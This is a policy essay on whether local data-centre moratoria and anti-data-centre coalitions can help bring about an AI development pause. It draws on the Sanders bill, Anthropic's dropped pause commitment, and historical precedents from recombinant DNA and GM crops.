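*AI Data Center Moratorium*, the bill text from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, quotes two public statements that together describe most of what a pause would need. An open letter from 2023 asked companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, with a pause that outsiders could verify and that would "include all key actors". A later statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that could outdo people at almost everything, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Holly Elmore, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, wants a treaty with a similar end point. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*, the pause would last until representative bodies could oversee AI and developers could proceed safely.

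A pause would also have to cover the computers that companies already own. Otherwise, companies could keep training better models without building new data centres. A typical local moratorium meets almost none of these requirements.

| What a pause needs | What a local moratorium does |
|---|---|
| Covers computers already in use | Restricts new data centres and sometimes expansions |
| Binds every leading developer and country | Binds anyone who wants to build in one city or county |
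| Lets outsiders verify compliance | Lets anyone see whether a building is going up, but not what the computers in other buildings are doing |
| Ends when AI meets a stated condition | Ends on a date, often after six months or a year |

Existing computers matter because companies keep finding ways to do more with them. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay for the campaign group ControlAI, cite an estimate that training GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost about $43,000, while training an equivalent model now costs about $73. Some of that nearly 600-fold fall must come from better chips, but some also comes from better training methods, which a freeze on new data centres would not stop.

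A freeze could still slow companies down, though. Suppose that each year a company doubles its computing power and better methods make each chip 2.5 times as productive. Its effective computing power grows fivefold a year. Without new computers it would grow 2.5-fold, and what had been a year's progress would take about 21 months. The slowdown might be greater, since researchers need computers to find better methods. With these invented growth rates, even a complete national freeze would fall well short of a pause, and the local restrictions of 2026 have not come close to a complete freeze.

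Anthropic's history shows why a pause has to bind every developer. Until February 2026, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company dropped this commitment mainly because of a collective action problem, since the risk depends on what all the leading developers do and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Scientific American reported that in June Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly halt work on the most capable models. The company now wanted developers to act together and in a way that others could verify, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai thought the proposal was received less well than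 the company had hoped.

A county or small country that turns away data centres is in much the same position as a company that pauses alone. Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022, but building in the region continued, as Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge points out in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Some of that investment would probably have gone there anyway, but the pause clearly did not hold back the region.

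Pause campaigners have a reason to care where data centres are, because location affects how easily a pause could be verified. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system that would prevent companies from training dangerously powerful models by restricting their access to computing power. Joep Meindertsma, who co-wrote the paper, founded PauseAI. Governments would enforce such a pause at data centres, and inspectors could check a few large campuses more easily than many scattered ones. Local refusals might therefore help if they led developers to build fewer, larger campuses at home, but they would do harm if they pushed computing into countries that would never sign a treaty.

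The simplest difference between a local moratorium and an AI pause is when they end. The AI Now Institute advises councils to make a moratorium last at least 180 days and notes that Groton, Connecticut, went on to adopt a ban. Neither restriction ends because AI has become safer. The Sanders bill ties the end of its restrictions to new AI laws, making it closer to a pause than any local measure, but companies could still train models on the computers they already had.

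### The case for joining data-centre opponents

AI safety campaigners are few compared with opponents of data centres. Stop the AI Race, a march in San Francisco in March 2026, drew about 200 people, and Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* calls it the largest AI safety protest in American history. Four months later Humans First, a group chaired by the Trump supporter Amy Kremer, announced a day of protest against 120 data-centre projects in 37 states, according to The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*. In November 2026, about 190,000 people voted for local restrictions.

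Alex McCoy, who works with left-wing allies for Humans First, argues that these numbers can become influence over legislation. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, McCoy says Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. AI safety campaigners cannot match the industry's money, so they need allies whom politicians already have to listen to. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that publicises the risk of extinction, wants campaigners to "run full speed ahead" towards people worried about their children or data centres. Existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll, so Transformer suggests the cause may not reach the agenda without a coalition.

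The Sanders bill is the best evidence for this view. It would halt building until Congress passes a list of laws, including one requiring government review of AI products before release. Safety campaigners therefore got one of their demands into a bill that appeals to the public because of electricity prices and local opposition. Understanding AI suggests that a moratorium on these terms could unite the two groups, because local opponents would get an immediate halt and safety campaigners would get leverage over the laws needed to end it.

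PauseAI, an international federation separate from PauseAI US, agrees with McCoy about the problem. It thinks politicians who privately accept the case for a pause will not act until enough voters demand one. But it is trying to win those voters over on catastrophic risk and a treaty, and it avoids association with general anti-AI campaigning. PauseAI US also recruits volunteers to run local groups, but these campaign for a global treaty and for state and federal safeguards on frontier models. Neither group's central demand is about data centres.

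Working together has sometimes been awkward. In February PauseAI organised a march in Britain with Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who went because he fears extinction, complained that it felt like generic left-wing criticism of big technology companies. Some on the left are just as uneasy. The journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's warnings about human survival had alienated part of the labour movement, where many people think the industry exaggerates what AI can do.

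### The case against

ControlAI rejects the alliance. Its page on US work lists data-centre moratoria, alongside AI deregulation, among the policies it does not support because they fail to address the risk of extinction. The group wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. It says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025 and helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to their representatives.

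Leahy and Alfour give two main reasons for opposing a national ban on data centres. First, companies that could not build in the United States would put the money into better algorithms or build abroad, and a Chinese company could develop superintelligence in any case. Second, they regard a national ban as unilateral disarmament, because computing power has military, scientific and economic uses. They would support limits on computing power only through international agreements that take effect once enough countries have joined, with inspections and penalties.

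The first reason applies equally to counties and countries, but the second hardly applies to counties. If Tucson refuses a data centre that is then built just outside the city limits, the United States has not lost any computing capacity. The second reason would carry much weight only if local opposition reduced the national total, and the industry's construction figures have so far kept rising.

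In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, expects safety campaigners to be the weakest members of any anti-AI coalition, since groups concerned about jobs, wealth and the environment have larger constituencies. The first provisions legislators drop in negotiations would be the ones safety campaigners care about. Leicht also expects politicians to seek a quick domestic victory before the next presidential primaries and put off the treaty, which is the hardest part. Leicht thinks a domestic pause without a treaty would be worse than no pause, because the talent, money and computing power would regroup in other countries, possibly beyond the reach of any democracy.

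Leicht accepts the common argument that radical demands can make moderate ones look reasonable, but only if there are moderates who want a gentler version of the same thing. The Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman instead attacked the whole idea of the Sanders bill within hours. Leicht expects other politicians to condemn the moratorium as an easy way to show they are not against technology. Leicht would rather put the effort into transparency rules first, then independent audits of AI companies, and then narrow regulation of whatever problems the audits find.

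Purser adds that a moratorium tries to slow AI indirectly, by regulating buildings to limit computing. It also affects much besides AI, which accounted for only about a quarter of data centres' work in 2025. The problem is probably smaller for new projects, since most of the largest are being built for AI. Purser also fears that a moratorium led by progressives could turn AI safety into a left-wing cause just when it needs support from both parties.

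Local opposition to data centres crosses party lines, as the November votes showed, but moratorium bills have been more partisan. Maine's House split largely along party lines over its bill, and the sponsors of the national moratorium bill are two of the country's best-known left-wing politicians. A campaigner who helps a township in Ohio therefore runs a much smaller risk of partisanship than one who campaigns for the Sanders bill.

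The objection about water is harder to answer. In September 2025 more than a hundred people spoke against a data centre in Howell Township, Michigan, at a meeting that ran past 2 a.m., and almost two-thirds of them mentioned water. Understanding AI says that data centres use little water compared with farms, factories or leisure. That national comparison does not rule out a local shortage, and how much water a site uses depends heavily on how it cools its computers. Still, AI safety campaigners rely on people believing experts, and repeating a claim they know to be exaggerated would put that trust at risk. They could instead support neighbours who object to paying for a data centre's power lines, because utilities sometimes pass those costs on to all their customers.

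### Local fights as a route to democratic control

A third group cares less about slowing AI than about who makes decisions about it. Jacobin calls blocking data centres "a tempting shortcut" and argues that moratoria will not achieve the real task of building democratic oversight of how AI develops. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), however, argues that a moratorium can work if officials use the time to gather data and make companies disclose more, and if legislators, companies and residents work together.

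AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* treats local fights as a step towards national law. One town's data centre can raise electricity bills across a whole utility's territory, and developers respond to opposition by moving to a neighbouring area, as one did when it took a disputed Memphis project across the state line. The institute calls this a collective action problem that the federal government can deal with effectively. Senator Bernie Sanders used local action in a similar way in February, when he cited Denver's new moratorium in his office's *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* as proof that his own proposal was no longer a fringe idea. Purser objects that Denver had acted over land use and electricity rather than AI.

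Cambridge's citizens' board of 1976 is the most encouraging precedent for people who see local fights as practice in democracy, because residents with no scientific stake recommended rules that both sides could respect. But the board did not address the ethics of genetic engineering, and both the biotechnology industry's later model ordinance and Birmingham's data-centre rules of 2026 gave the public less say. People who hold this view should therefore pay at least as much attention to the permanent rules as to the moratorium.

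### What happens when a company meets the local demand

Understanding AI suggests that people who stop a data centre in their own neighbourhood may well lose interest in the wider effects of AI. It repeats Wired's observation that many factories making servers and electrical gear for data centres face virtually no opposition. This is strong evidence about opponents' motives, since someone who wanted to stop AI would have as much reason to object to a server factory as to a data centre.

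The movement in Cambridge did not last after it won the ordinance. Within about two years, the committee that enforced the ordinance had nearly collapsed, and the city later welcomed Biogen's taxes. New opponents appeared in East Cambridge, Somerville and Mission Hill, because each laboratory alarmed a new set of neighbours, but these separate disputes never became a lasting campaign against genetic engineering.

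Fear of rDNA also faded because years passed without a disaster and most scientists came to think that the early warnings had been too strong. That change of mind may have mattered more than the tax revenue. AI safety campaigners could face a similar problem even if they are right, since several years without a disaster would reassure the public whether or not the next generation of models was more dangerous.

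Opposition to GM crops lasted longer in places where people had a continuing financial reason for it. Organic seed growers in Jackson County, Oregon, would lose sales every year if GM pollen reached their fields, and the county's ban was still in force in early 2026. A data centre's neighbours also have lasting grievances, such as noise, but companies and legislatures can remove some of the most common ones. When TrueDot asked voters for their main worry about data centres, more than twice as many named electricity bills or strain on the grid as named harms from AI. New state laws that make data centres pay for their own power supply could satisfy many of the voters worried about bills or the grid without addressing concerns about AI.

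Safety campaigners would then be in a smaller coalition. They cannot accept a similar deal, because no payment to a county makes an AI model safer. This makes them more dependable opponents than most of their allies, but it also gives a developer who wants to end a dispute good reason to negotiate with those allies first.

### Whether local wins lead to override or to a national coalition

The history of GM crops gives campaigners good reason to fear that states will respond to local victories by taking away local powers. Within two years of the first Californian bans, nine states stopped their local governments from regulating seeds or GM crops. But judges struck down Maui's ban because they decided that Hawaii's existing laws preempted it. Courts can therefore overturn a local ban without any new legislation, so campaigners should check existing state law before they spend years on a ballot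 measure.

So far data-centre opponents have had more success in preserving local powers, and some Republicans in Congress have sponsored bills to protect local zoning. But those bills protect decisions about buildings, not about AI, and Trump's order of December 2025 made the same distinction. If campaigners persuade a council to say that it is restricting data centres because AI is dangerous, the federal government may treat the decision as AI regulation, which it wants to override, rather than as zoning, which it has tolerated. Giving that reason would also make the decision easier to challenge in court.

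In Europe, local opponents did help build the network of GMO-free regions, and the EU eventually gave national governments the opt-out. That took more than eleven years, even though most of the public, the supermarkets and several national governments already supported the regions. Campaigners who expect dangerous AI within a few years cannot wait that long.

Data-centre opponents are organising across borders faster than the GMO-free regions did. *Taking on AI, capitalism and ecological harm* (Turki, 2026) describes days of action in early November 2026, when protesters occupied a Microsoft construction site in Amsterdam and others organised opposition in Berlin. The groups were very diverse, but all wanted a moratorium on new large data centres. Down With Data Centers, a coalition of activists, unions and technology workers, is planning protests for 23 and 24 January 2027 and had actions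 in nineteen countries by mid-November. It objects to AI itself as well as to the buildings, citing job losses, surveillance, automated weapons and disinformation. But one of its slogans is "Stop the AI hype!", which is awkward for campaigners who think that AI will soon be more powerful than most people realise.

The prospects for a pause depend on what national politicians take from such a coalition. In August, Axios asked likely Democratic presidential candidates about Sanders's push for a pause. The offices of Senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker both pointed to a bill that would make data centres pay for their own energy, according to *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (Axios, 2026). Only Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna were competing to be the toughest on data centres.

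Contrary to Leicht's prediction, Governor Hochul adopted a gentler version of a radical demand when she replaced New York's moratorium bill with an order that covered fewer projects, and the Republican governor of Texas imposed a pause of his own. But these orders dealt with environmental permits and grid connections, and neither limited what companies may do with an AI model. This fits Leicht's other prediction, that moderates would adopt the popular parts of the cause and drop its concern with catastrophic risk. McCoy could reply that safety campaigners had barely begun to organise within the coalition when the governors acted, and the 2027 state legislative sessions will be a better test.

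### Where the analogy with seeds and laboratories fails

A county can keep GM maize out of its fields by banning it, but banning data centres does not reduce the county's use of AI, because its schools, employers and residents use models that run on computers elsewhere.

Local refusal can fully protect residents from a data centre's noise, but not from the harms that a pause is meant to prevent. People in Cambridge worried that microbes might escape from a laboratory through the drains, and moving the laboratory to another city would have moved much of that risk with it. But if an AI model helps someone make a weapon, or if people lose control of it, a town that refused a data centre is no safer than a town that accepted one.

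European farmers grow almost no GM crops, yet they feed their animals on GM soy from the Americas. Even if local campaigns stopped all data-centre construction in a country, it could likewise go on using AI from abroad, with less say over how companies develop it. European opponents of GM farming could count their result as a success because many of them wanted to protect local fields, but a pause campaigner could not, because AI development would continue elsewhere.

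The closest historical equivalent to an AI pause is the moratorium that biologists agreed among themselves in 1974, before any city was involved. They stopped certain experiments, wherever they worked, until they had agreed on how to do them safely. It helped that they were academics with no products to sell and that most of the Americans depended on NIH funding. AI companies compete for customers and investors, and Anthropic's change of policy shows how hard it is for one company to hold back alone.

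### Local tools that might reach model safety

Local governments can set conditions on data centres as well as refuse them. AI Now Institute's *Reject Data Centers That Do Not Fit Within Locality’s Goals* advises councils that cannot ban data centres to set requirements and turn down applications that do not meet them. Most such requirements concern effects on the community, such as electricity, water or noise. A requirement to test AI models for dangerous abilities would be much harder to defend as a land-use rule, and the company that owns the building is often not the one that trains the model.

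A city has more freedom to set conditions when it is offering tax breaks. Independence approved $6.26 billion in tax breaks for Nebius's campus, and a council offering that much could ask the company to disclose which customers rent the computers and how much of the site any one of them can use for a single training run. Disclosure could help governments keep track of where the largest training runs are possible, which they would need to know to verify a pause, though it would not make a model safer. A developer might refuse because its customers value secrecy, and another city might offer the tax breaks without asking for disclosure.

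Inspection worked in Cambridge because the hazard was in the laboratory, where an inspector could examine the safety cabinets, the waste and the strain of bacteria. In a data centre, an inspector could check the generators and count the racks of computers, but could not tell whether a company was training a dangerous model or running ordinary business software. That would require access to the software and people who understood it, which few cities have. The model might also be trained in one state and used in all the others.

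Cities could influence AI products more directly through purchasing. They buy AI software for offices, schools and police departments, and could refuse to buy from companies that do not publish their safety tests. A single contract, however, gives a city little leverage. Anthropic (2026) proposed safety obligations for developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. A $5 million city contract would equal about 1% of annual AI revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

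But purchasing requirements, like Vermont's food label, can have effects beyond the places that adopt them. A company that has written a safety report for one customer can give it to all the others at almost no cost, so if a few dozen cities asked for the same report, companies might publish it for everyone. This would give people more information about models but wouldn't stop anyone from developing them. If the requirement became expensive, companies would probably ask Congress for a weaker national rule, as the food manufacturers did.

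A county could also add a clause to its data-centre ban that forbids companies to supply untested AI models to its residents. The clause would be almost impossible to enforce and would probably not survive a lawsuit, though a dispute over what counts as "untested" might attract some attention. San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters and Anthropic has an office, has less power over AI companies than Cambridge had over Harvard. Harvard could not move, whereas an AI company can rent offices in another city, and most of its computers are already elsewhere.

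Rules that directly govern model safety have to apply to the developer, as Anthropic's proposal would. Purser suggests that Congress protect employees who report dangers and fund an AI safety institute with the power to evaluate frontier models. Local officials cannot pass such laws, but they can lobby for them.

### What a campaigner could reasonably conclude

Someone who favours the alliance should join it for political influence and expect little direct effect on AI. The most useful contribution would be a short, fully drafted provision on model safety that a sympathetic legislator could add to a state data-centre bill. Jackson County's ban survived because its campaigners had handed in their signatures before the legislature wrote its exemption, and safety campaigners could be equally well prepared. If states pass another round of data-centre laws in 2027 and none of them mentions model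 safety, that would suggest that the alliance isn't working and that Leicht is right that safety campaigners lose out when the bargaining starts.

A campaigner who thinks that every month of delay matters would choose different targets. Moratoria in counties with no proposed data centre probably delay nothing. The few campuses large enough to train the most advanced models are more vulnerable, and state and federal decisions on gas pipelines and air pollution have already held up Project Jupiter. But if a campus is delayed, its chips might go to a competitor whose building is ready, so the campaigner could change which company leads without slowing the field.

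It makes sense for someone persuaded by ControlAI to stay out of local disputes. They don't need to oppose the residents, since local refusals have not visibly weakened the United States or driven its leading AI developers abroad. The harder problem is finding enough voters who care about superintelligence itself. ControlAI's 195,000 messages suggest that some do, although one person can send several. A treaty would also need comparable support in other countries.

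People who mainly want democratic control have the most to gain from local action, because a public hearing or the release of a secret agreement is already part of what they want. They should resist final rules that exclude the public from later decisions. If they want citizens to judge AI models as well as data centres, they could campaign for a body like Cambridge's review board at the state or national level, where a government could require developers to follow the board's recommendations.
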